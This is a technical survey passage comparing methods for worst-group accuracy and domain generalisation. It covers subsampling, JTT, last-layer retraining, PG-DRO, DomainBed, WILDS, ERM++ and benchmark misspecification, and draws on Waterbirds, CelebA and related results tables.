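Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two ways of balancing the data before training with ERM. Subsampling keeps all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. Reweighting, which Sagawa and colleagues tested as upweighting, keeps all the data but draws from every group equally often. With either method, the background in Waterbirds no longer predicts the type of bird.

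Each method was tuned by trying 50 random combinations of settings and keeping the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and the toxic-comment dataset from *WILDS*, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ERM, 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Subsampling achieved about three quarters of group DRO's gain over ERM. The remaining difference comes entirely from MultiNLI, since subsampling averaged 82.2% on the other three datasets and group DRO 81.3%.

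Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn many other patterns to do well. Subsampling discards 96% of the pairs to remove the mild correlation between these words and the labels, while group DRO can give the rare groups extra weight and still learn from the rest of the data.

Group labels mattered most for tuning. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered group DRO's average by 14.9 points to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached when tuned with group labels. On these benchmarks, labelling the validation set helped more than labelling the whole training set and using group DRO.

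Subsampling also needs less regularisation than group DRO or reweighting. With only a weak penalty on the network's parameters and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting lost 12. Reweighting examples can have little effect once a network fits all of them, but removing examples changes what the network has to fit.

A developer with no group labels for training can still balance the classes. Reweighting by class helps because rare groups often belong to rare classes, and it averaged 76.2%. In CelebA, for example, only 15% of people are blond, so reweighting by class gives more weight to blond people, including the rare group of blond men. Subsampling by class averaged only 69.6%, perhaps because a random selection can discard most of a rare group.

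### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Just Train Twice*, uses a network's mistakes in place of group labels:

1. Train a network with ERM and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated $\lambda$ times.

A network stopped early in training has mostly learned the easy cue, so the examples it misclassifies (the error set) should include many where that cue is misleading. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But these made up only 19% of the set, and more than half of it was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to waterbirds being the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set reduced worst-group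 accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT works partly by balancing the classes.

Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered performance by only 0.7 points. The number of images from each group therefore matters much more than which images they are, and JTT is in effect a rough way to reweight groups.

JTT needs a fixed error set to work well. Liu and colleagues compared it with CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst-fitting fraction of examples and keeps updating which examples these are. CVaR DRO reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds, because this fraction alternated between the rare group and others. JTT fell to 77.1% when they updated its error set every ten epochs.

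JTT still needs group labels for tuning. Its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy. On Waterbirds, tuning with 119 labelled validation images worked as well as tuning with the full set of about 1,200, but with about 60, worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0%.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed only the final layer of a network, which combines its features into a prediction. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

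1. Train the whole network with ERM on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group.

The third step is ordinary logistic regression. The researchers repeated it on ten random balanced subsets of the validation data and averaged the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO.

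This works because an ERM network may encode the right feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing Waterbirds networks the same birds on a plain grey background. An ERM network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the first two recognised birds almost as well.

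These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given them good features for birds. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images of a digit, 0 or 1, above a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit was the spurious feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network with a retrained last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as one trained on vehicles alone. It could not when the digit always matched the label, unless simpler pictures replaced the vehicles. Last-layer retraining can therefore fail when the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly and is much easier to learn than the real one.

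Last-layer retraining also affects some biases less than others. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, a network trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with their original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

Last-layer retraining sometimes helps even without group labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that the main reason is a better balance of groups in the held-out data. When the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, retraining gave no improvement over ERM. Some methods improve the balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $\exp(-\gamma\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM network gives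 to the correct label. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat p=0.9$. Examples from rare groups tend to have a low $\hat p$, so they gain weight.

### Estimating the groups

Another option is to keep group DRO but predict most of the group labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) presents PG-DRO, which first trains a classifier on a small labelled set to recognise the spurious attribute, such as the background. The classifier then gives every training image a probability for each background. A waterbird image with a 70% probability of a water background counts as 0.7 of a waterbird on water and 0.3 of a waterbird on land.

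With $q_{ig}$ as the share of example $i$ that belongs to group $g$, and $\tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig}$ as the group's estimated size, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\Big\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Big\}$$

If every share is 0 or 1, this is group DRO with the adjustment for group size. Fractional shares are useful for ambiguous photographs, such as a bird on a shoreline.

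PG-DRO needs few group labels. With labels for only 5% of the validation set, it had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on Waterbirds (about 60 labelled images) and 89.4% on CelebA (about 990).

Other methods infer the training groups without any labelled examples of the spurious attribute. According to Jo and colleagues, EIIL does this by searching for the division of the data that most strongly violates the IRM constraint. In Ghosal and Li's comparison, EIIL reached 78.7% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, well below PG-DRO's 91.0% and 90.0%.

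### Comparing the methods

The table gives worst-group accuracies. The "published" figures for JTT, last-layer retraining and PG-DRO come from the papers that introduced them, and those for ERM and group DRO come from Liu and colleagues' comparison with JTT. The "rerun" figures come from Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned all their methods in the same way. Every method used a group-labelled validation set for tuning.

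| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds, published | CelebA, published | Waterbirds, rerun | CelebA, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | Validation set | 72.6% | 47.2% | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Reweighting by class | None | Validation set | – | – | 86.1% | 82.9% |
| JTT | None | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Reweighting by group | Whole training set | Validation set | – | – | 87.6% | 84.3% |
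| Subsampling by group | Whole training set | Validation set | – | – | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | – | – |
| PG-DRO | Validation set | Validation set | 91.0% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Group DRO | Whole training set | Validation set | 91.4% | 88.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |

In the rerun, group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 19 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 42 points to 7 on CelebA, mostly because ERM does much better. JTT's lead over ERM disappears. Many of the remaining differences are within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.4 points for group DRO on Waterbirds and 7.7 for JTT on CelebA.

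Last-layer retraining and PG-DRO match group DRO's published results using group labels only for the validation set. On these two datasets, a developer who has a group-labelled validation set gains little by adding group labels to the training data too.

### Eight training images per rare group

Rare groups can be much smaller than in these benchmarks. The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods on nine versions of five image datasets. In eight versions, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The ninth contained microscope images of ovarian follicles and had at least 93 training images per group.

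For each version, the researchers trained one network from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct it. Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods based on tools for explaining a network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC trains the network further, with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
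- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher checks each edited image, and if the correct label is still the original one, the image joins the training data with that label.

All of these except CFKD need group labels. The researchers ran them once with the true labels and once with labels inferred using SpRAy, which clusters images by the features the network relied on. They could get usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and usually had to mark the clusters by hand. The table shows average worst-group accuracy.

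| Method | All nine, true labels | Five versions, true labels | Same five, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Last-layer retraining | 36% | 44% | 39% |
| P-ClArC | 48% | 52% | 41% |
| Group DRO | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| RR-ClArC | 61% | 58% | 48% |
| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 63% | 64% | 64% |

CFKD held up best, but unlike the other methods, it had a teacher, and this was a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert. It also failed on one of the two tumour datasets, where its worst-group accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 42.1% with no correction and 75.6% for group DRO.

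The study's design put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the study retrained the layer on images from the original training set, usually just 32. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so there was little left to learn from them. On the follicles, with 372 images and more initial mistakes, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method, 70.8%. The study also started group DRO from the biased network instead of training a new one. It did not test JTT or simple balancing.

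Tuning was unreliable for every method that relied on group accuracy. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search over many settings can easily find a model that gets both right by luck. On a dataset of smiling faces with a watermark as the spurious feature, SpRAy put 30 images in one rare group, but only 20% of them belonged there. With these labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6% to 12.6%, while group DRO's rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. Wrong labels are unlikely to be better than correct ones, so such a large rise suggests that chance played a large part in model selection.

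### A spurious feature that nobody labelled

Suppose a developer has labelled the backgrounds in Waterbirds but has not noticed that most waterbird photographs have a watermark. Balancing the four groups makes the background uninformative, but the watermark still predicts the label within each type of background. Group DRO has the same problem, because it only changes the weights of those groups. PG-DRO doesn't help either, because it estimates the background.

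Last-layer retraining could make the model rely more on the watermark if the held-out photographs have the same watermarks, because the new layer can no longer use the background. If the photographs come from a source without watermarks, the new layer will probably learn to ignore watermarks, even though nobody labelled them.

JTT might help by accident. If its first network relies on the watermark, the error set will contain many waterbirds without the watermark. But the developer would choose the stopping point and $\lambda$ using the background groups, so the tuning would not favour settings that fix the watermark problem. Worst-group accuracy over those groups could be excellent even if the problem remained. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that such tests only confirm that a model avoids the known spurious features, and that removing these features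 can lead it to use unknown ones.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen in a simple linear model. Each feature adds to the correct label's score when it points to that label and subtracts from it otherwise. Suppose the bird's shape counts for 2, the background for 1.5 and the watermark for 3. A waterbird on water with no watermark scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the model gets it right. Once training removes the background's influence, the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the model gets it wrong. Alavi proved that, in this model, removing a spurious feature never lowers the worst accuracy over all combinations of features but can lower the accuracy for a particular combination.

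*Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of 12 datasets, found that without group labels, even for tuning, the available methods improved on ERM only for spurious correlations and class imbalance. If the training data has no labels for the spurious attribute, group-based methods can only treat each class as a group.

The training data alone cannot always show which feature is spurious, but edited images can help. If CFKD added a watermark to a photo of a landbird and the network then predicted "waterbird", the teacher would see that the bird had not changed, which could reveal that the watermark is a spurious feature.

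Alavi's method, PEEL, instead proposes types of edit, such as replacing the background, and measures how much each changes the network's output. It then retrains the network on edited images. On Waterbirds, a version of PEEL that looks for suspicious features in the network's mistakes beat methods that use group labels when it could choose from a library containing the right edits. With automatically generated edits, it beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

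An automatic check has to confirm that each edit leaves the bird unchanged. In the linear model, if the remaining spurious features match the label in every training example, accepting a single edit that changes the bird can make the classifier ignore the bird's shape entirely.

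## How the two objectives perform on unseen domains

Waterbirds and CelebA test models on groups that also occur in training. The standard benchmark for domains absent from training is DomainBed, a suite of image datasets and code that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in July 2020. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. The first release compared ERM, IRM, group DRO and six other methods under the same conditions.

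### DomainBed

The suite has seven datasets:

- Colored MNIST, with its three domains.
- Rotated MNIST, where each domain shows digits at a different angle from 0 to 75 degrees.
- PACS, with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- VLCS, with photographs from four existing collections.
- Office-Home, with everyday objects in four styles.
- Terra Incognita, with wildlife photographs from four camera locations.
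- DomainNet, with objects in several styles.

The procedure was the same for every dataset and method:

1. Hold out one domain for testing and train on the others, keeping back 20% of their images for validation.
2. Train 20 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
4. Repeat this with every other domain as the test domain and average the results.

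Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Group DRO used the training domains as its groups, so it had no labels for spurious attributes.

The third step is model selection, and it is difficult because no validation data comes from the test domain. The study compared three rules, which make different assumptions:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on the validation images from all training domains together. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
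- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains extra networks without one of the training domains and measures their accuracy on it. It picks the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains are random draws from the same pool of domains.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the network with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method.

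The table shows accuracy on held-out domains in the first release.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain selection | IRM, training-domain selection | Group DRO, training-domain selection | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle | Group DRO, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
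| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 33.7% | 41.6% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

With training-domain selection, neither IRM nor group DRO beat ERM on average. Most of their shortfall came from DomainNet. Without it, the three methods were nearly tied, averaging 71.3% for ERM, 71.1% for IRM and 70.9% for group DRO. With leave-one-domain-out selection, the averages over all seven datasets were lower but in the same order, at 63.8% for ERM, 62.9% for IRM and 61.8% for group DRO. None of the nine methods beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

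ERM also beat the best results in earlier papers, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, in which the model trains on randomly cropped, recoloured or greyscale copies of the images. With augmentation, a developer who suspects that colour is unreliable can randomise it by hand, whereas IRM is supposed to learn that colour is unreliable from the differences between domains. The study used no augmentation on the two MNIST datasets, where it would have shown the model which feature to ignore.

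A later version of DomainBed covers 14 methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with showing that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation.

### Why model selection is part of the method

On Colored MNIST, IRM scores 51.8% with training-domain selection and 70.2% with oracle selection. Both scores come from the same hyperparameter search, so the search did produce good invariant networks, but training-domain selection failed to pick them.

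These scores are averages over three choices of test domain, and only one is hard. When one of the training domains has reversed colours, colour is only weakly related to the label in the pooled data, and even ERM should learn to use the digit. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts the label in both training domains. A network that relies on colour then classifies about 85% of the validation images correctly, while one that relies on the digit cannot exceed 75%. Training-domain selection therefore picks the first network, which gets about 10% in the test domain. One score of 10% and two of about 73% average 52%, and all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%.

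Leave-one-domain-out selection gave even worse results, with 36.3% for IRM and 34.2% for ERM. When there are only two training domains, holding one out leaves a single domain for training, so IRM can't be used to compare domains.

A developer could instead select models by IRM's own objective on validation images, since the penalty should expose a network that relies on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention earlier work that selected by a method's own loss, but they did not include this rule in their comparison. The rule is hard to apply to IRM because the penalty weight is one of the hyperparameters to choose, and objectives with different weights are not comparable.

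*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concludes that a method without a rule for model selection is incomplete. Choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem too, and it needs an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains. The usual rule is to pick the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the training domains. This rewards any feature that predicts the label in those domains, which contradicts IRM's assumption that some of these features will not predict the label in new domains.

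With oracle model selection, IRM averages 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7%, group DRO 69.6% and IRM 69.0%, so better model selection would not have been enough for either objective to beat ERM's average there.

### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that nobody needs to classify cartoons with a model trained only on photographs, because collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. The shifts in *WILDS* are closer to real problems. Koh and colleagues also used a more suitable rule for model selection, with validation data from domains in neither the training set nor the test set. For the wildlife task, the validation photographs came from a third set of cameras.

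The table shows results for nine of the ten tasks. IRM does not apply easily to the tenth, detecting wheat heads, where ERM scored 51.2% and group DRO 47.9%. The "no shift" column shows how well ERM does without the shift. Depending on the task, this means testing on new data from the training domains, adding test-domain examples to the training data, or reporting average instead of worst-case accuracy.

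| Task | New at test time | Measure | ERM, no shift | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera locations | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Biological activity of molecules | Molecular scaffolds | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
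| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Countries | Worst correlation, urban or rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Users | Accuracy, 10th-percentile user | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | Repositories | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments | Only the group proportions | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

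Both IRM and group DRO scored below ERM on every task with new domains. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points on the tumour task. Others are larger, such as on cell images, where IRM's accuracy was less than a third of ERM's.

The exception is the toxic-comment task, which is a pure subpopulation shift. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 14 points, but it was still 22 points below average accuracy under ERM. IRM raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points, which Koh and colleagues attribute to their implementation sampling the minority groups more often.

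Theory suggests that IRM fails when it has too few training domains, but this explanation is less convincing here than for a dataset with three or four domains. The wildlife data comes from 323 camera locations. The molecules have 120,084 scaffolds, or core structures, but there are fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average. IRM's penalty has to detect differences between domains, and with so few examples in each, most of the differences it measures are probably due to chance.

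Koh and colleagues chose shifts that lower performance, so *WILDS* does not show how common such shifts are. They left out several realistic shifts that they found caused no appreciable drop, including changes of location in object recognition for self-driving cars.

### ERM++ and pretrained weights

Later work made ERM harder to beat. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the standard objective but tuned parts of training that DomainBed had fixed:

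- Training continues until validation accuracy on the training domains stops improving, with a cap four times as high as DomainBed's.
- A second run then uses the same schedule on all the data, including the validation images.
- The new final layer trains alone for several hundred steps, so that its initially random weights do not disrupt the pretrained features.
- The final model averages the parameters from many points in training.
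- The starting weights come from a better pretraining procedure.

These changes raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9% on the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST, with the same type of network, a ResNet-50. The best earlier combination of specialised methods had reached 68.1%. Adding one of those methods, MIRO, to ERM++ raised the average by only half a point, to 69.4%. The gain from ERM to ERM++ is several times the differences between ERM, IRM and group DRO in DomainBed. The main comparison doesn't include IRM or group DRO, so it doesn't show how much they would gain from the same tuning.

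Several of these changes help the network keep what it learned in pretraining, and if pretraining included images like those in the held-out domain, that domain isn't really unseen. Teterwak and colleagues give the example of a model that is pretrained on photographs, trained on sketches and then tested on photographs. When DomainBed holds out the photographs in PACS, the network trains on none of them, but it starts from weights trained on ImageNet's photographs. In DomainBed's first release, ERM was 97.8% accurate on held-out photographs, against 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. Photographs may also be easier to classify, so these figures alone don't show how much pretraining contributed.

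Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided a more direct leak in Rotated MNIST by dividing the digits between the domains. The usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a model has already seen each test digit in another orientation. Domains are harder to separate in pretraining data, particularly web data.

The problem grows with the amount of pretraining. With ViT-B, a larger network, ERM++ raised the average from 61.1% to 78.6%, partly by using different pretrained weights. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether domain generalisation methods are improving or stronger pretraining explains the better scores. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks are no longer hard enough for large pretrained models, possibly because the pretraining data included the test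 images or similar ones.

All methods in a comparison can benefit from the same leak, so it does not necessarily favour ERM. But it can inflate absolute scores, and it can reduce the gain from a special objective because the pretrained features may already work in the held-out domain.

### When knowing the domain helps

In *Domain Generalization*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) attribute ERM's success to the type of shift in the benchmarks. In most of the datasets, an image's correct label does not depend on the domain, so a dog is labelled a dog in both photographs and sketches. This is covariate shift, so pooling the data is reasonable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly observed that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which the domain affects how labels relate to images.

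However, $P(Y|X)$ can change between domains, as in an example Zhu and colleagues give from sentiment labelling. Of five annotators who read a sentence about the appearance of old people, two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is a domain, no single label is right in all of them.

Their remedy is domain-informed ERM, which gives the model some information $M$ about the domain along with each input, both in training and in use. For an annotator, $M$ could be their age, and for an image, a description of its style. Let $f_{\mathrm{pool}}$ be the best classifier that sees only the input and $f_{\mathrm{DI}}$ the best one that also sees $M$. Their error rates $R_{\mathrm{pool}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{DI}}$ satisfy

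$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\mathrm{pool}}\neq f_{\mathrm{DI}}\}\big]\;\le\;R_{\mathrm{pool}}-R_{\mathrm{DI}}\;\le\;P(f_{\mathrm{pool}}\neq f_{\mathrm{DI}})$$

where $\gamma$ is the difference in probability between the two likeliest labels once $M$ is known. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one when the classifiers disagree and zero otherwise.

For example, suppose younger annotators call a comment offensive 90% of the time and older ones 20% of the time, with equal numbers of each. Overall, 55% call it offensive, so the best pooled answer is "offensive", which is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that knows the age group is wrong 10% of the time for younger annotators and 20% for older ones, or 15% on average. The two classifiers disagree only for older annotators, who make up half the total and for whom $\gamma$ is 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.3. This equals the actual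 gain of 30 percentage points. Under covariate shift, the best answer is the same with or without $M$, so the gain is zero.

Zhu and colleagues report that domain-informed ERM beats pooled ERM on language and vision tasks where $P(Y|X)$ changes. Unlike IRM, domain-informed ERM keeps features whose relation to the label varies and learns how that relation varies. It needs information $M$ about the new domain at test time. Zhu and colleagues note that a sample of unlabelled inputs can serve as $M$, but this brings the problem closer to domain adaptation. The theory covers only average error over new domains from the same pool as the training domains, so it does not guarantee low error on an unusual one.

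### Label noise

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) identified label noise as one condition under which IRM and group DRO should beat ERM. Their theory concerns a linear classifier with more parameters than training examples, which can memorise any example it would otherwise get wrong. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising examples makes the weights larger.

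Suppose a spurious feature matches the true label in a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ training examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are then flipped at random. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) A classifier based on the invariant features has to memorise the flipped examples. One based on the spurious feature has to memorise more, and the difference is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

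With 1,000 examples, $\gamma=0.95$ and no label noise, the spurious classifier has to memorise 50 examples and the invariant classifier doesn't have to memorise any. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the spurious classifier has to memorise 275 and the invariant classifier 250, which halves the invariant classifier's advantage from 50 examples to 25. If the invariant rule needs larger weights than the spurious one, noise can be enough to make ERM learn the spurious rule.

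Qiao and Low show that IRM, V-REx and group DRO resist this effect and did better than ERM in synthetic experiments. This may help explain IRM's success on Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong by design. On real datasets, however, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that resistance to noise improves performance, even after they added label noise. They suspect that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in theory.

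### Newer comparisons and copied baselines

IRM has done no better in more recent comparisons. In Nguyen and colleagues' June 2026 results on PACS, ERM averages 83.8% and IRM 81.1%. Most of the difference comes from sketches, where ERM scores 77.1% and IRM 71.1%. The two are almost equal on photographs.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* extends this kind of evaluation to models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares nine methods on six datasets and six combinations of input types, with the same networks, data splits and model selection for every method. It also tests the methods when one type of input is corrupted or missing.

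Such shared conditions matter because some papers compare a new method only with baseline scores copied from earlier work. For example, *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) took its ERM and group DRO results on one animal dataset from the benchmark's paper. It used the benchmark's code and mostly its default settings, which reduces but does not remove the risk that the new method and the baselines were tested under different conditions.

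The choice of baseline can decide such a comparison. ERM's accuracy on PACS is 85.7% in the first release of DomainBed, 84.2% in the ERM++ comparison, 83.8% in Nguyen and colleagues' table and 76.7% in Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments. A new method that scored 85% would beat all of these baselines except DomainBed's. ERM++ reaches 89.8%.

### Whether the benchmarks can detect a benefit

A possible defence of invariant learning is that these benchmarks do not test its purpose, which is to stop models relying on spurious features. In *WILDS* and DomainBed, models that are more accurate on the training domains are usually more accurate on the test domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This would be surprising if spurious features mattered in these benchmarks, because relying on them should raise accuracy on the training domains and lower it on the test domain.

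Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. They prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They therefore call a benchmark misspecified if it still shows accuracy on the line, because it cannot reveal such reliance. Most of the leading datasets they examined are misspecified in this way.

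Invariant learning can outperform ERM only if the spurious relation changes so much that using the spurious feature does harm. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour beats one that uses the digit wherever colour predicts the label correctly more than 75% of the time. If that rate were 78% in the test domain instead of 10%, relying on colour would improve accuracy, and ERM would deservedly win.

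Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If another hospital's X-rays also show mostly treated patients, the model will do well there too. It will fail on the untreated patients who need the diagnosis, but a test set with few of them would not show this.

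*Spawrious* (2023) makes a related criticism. Apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed's datasets have new domains but no deliberate spurious correlations, while Waterbirds and CelebA have spurious correlations but no new domains. Colored MNIST has both, but *Spawrious* describes it as too simple to represent real problems.

Accuracy on the line does not always hold. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found real datasets where the models most accurate on the training distribution did worse under a shift, and argued that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models. Label noise can also reverse the pattern, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found on Colored MNIST and on satellite images with an added spurious correlation. On the satellite images, the usual pattern returned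 when training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong labels.

These results weaken the evidence against IRM and group DRO, but they don't show that either method works. The benchmarks contain many real shifts, and if relying on spurious features doesn't hurt performance under those shifts, a developer facing similar ones has little reason to replace ERM. Tests that strongly reverse a spurious correlation give only modest support for the alternatives. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them at test time. The specialised methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM did worse than chance, and they still fell far short of a model trained on data without the correlation.

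### Failures that averages hide

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that spurious features do cause harm in existing benchmarks, but only on some test examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the type of network, the pretraining and the hyperparameters. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test domain for a subset on which the models most accurate in training do worst, by minimising the correlation across models between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the subset. They measured the final correlation on models the search had not used, to avoid fitting the quirks of particular models.

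The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples | Size of subset | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, one held-out hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another held-out hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
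| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. A developer who chose the model with the best average would therefore tend to get one that did worse on most of the images. Certain conditions affecting the lining of the lungs were more common in the subset (68%) than overall (61%).

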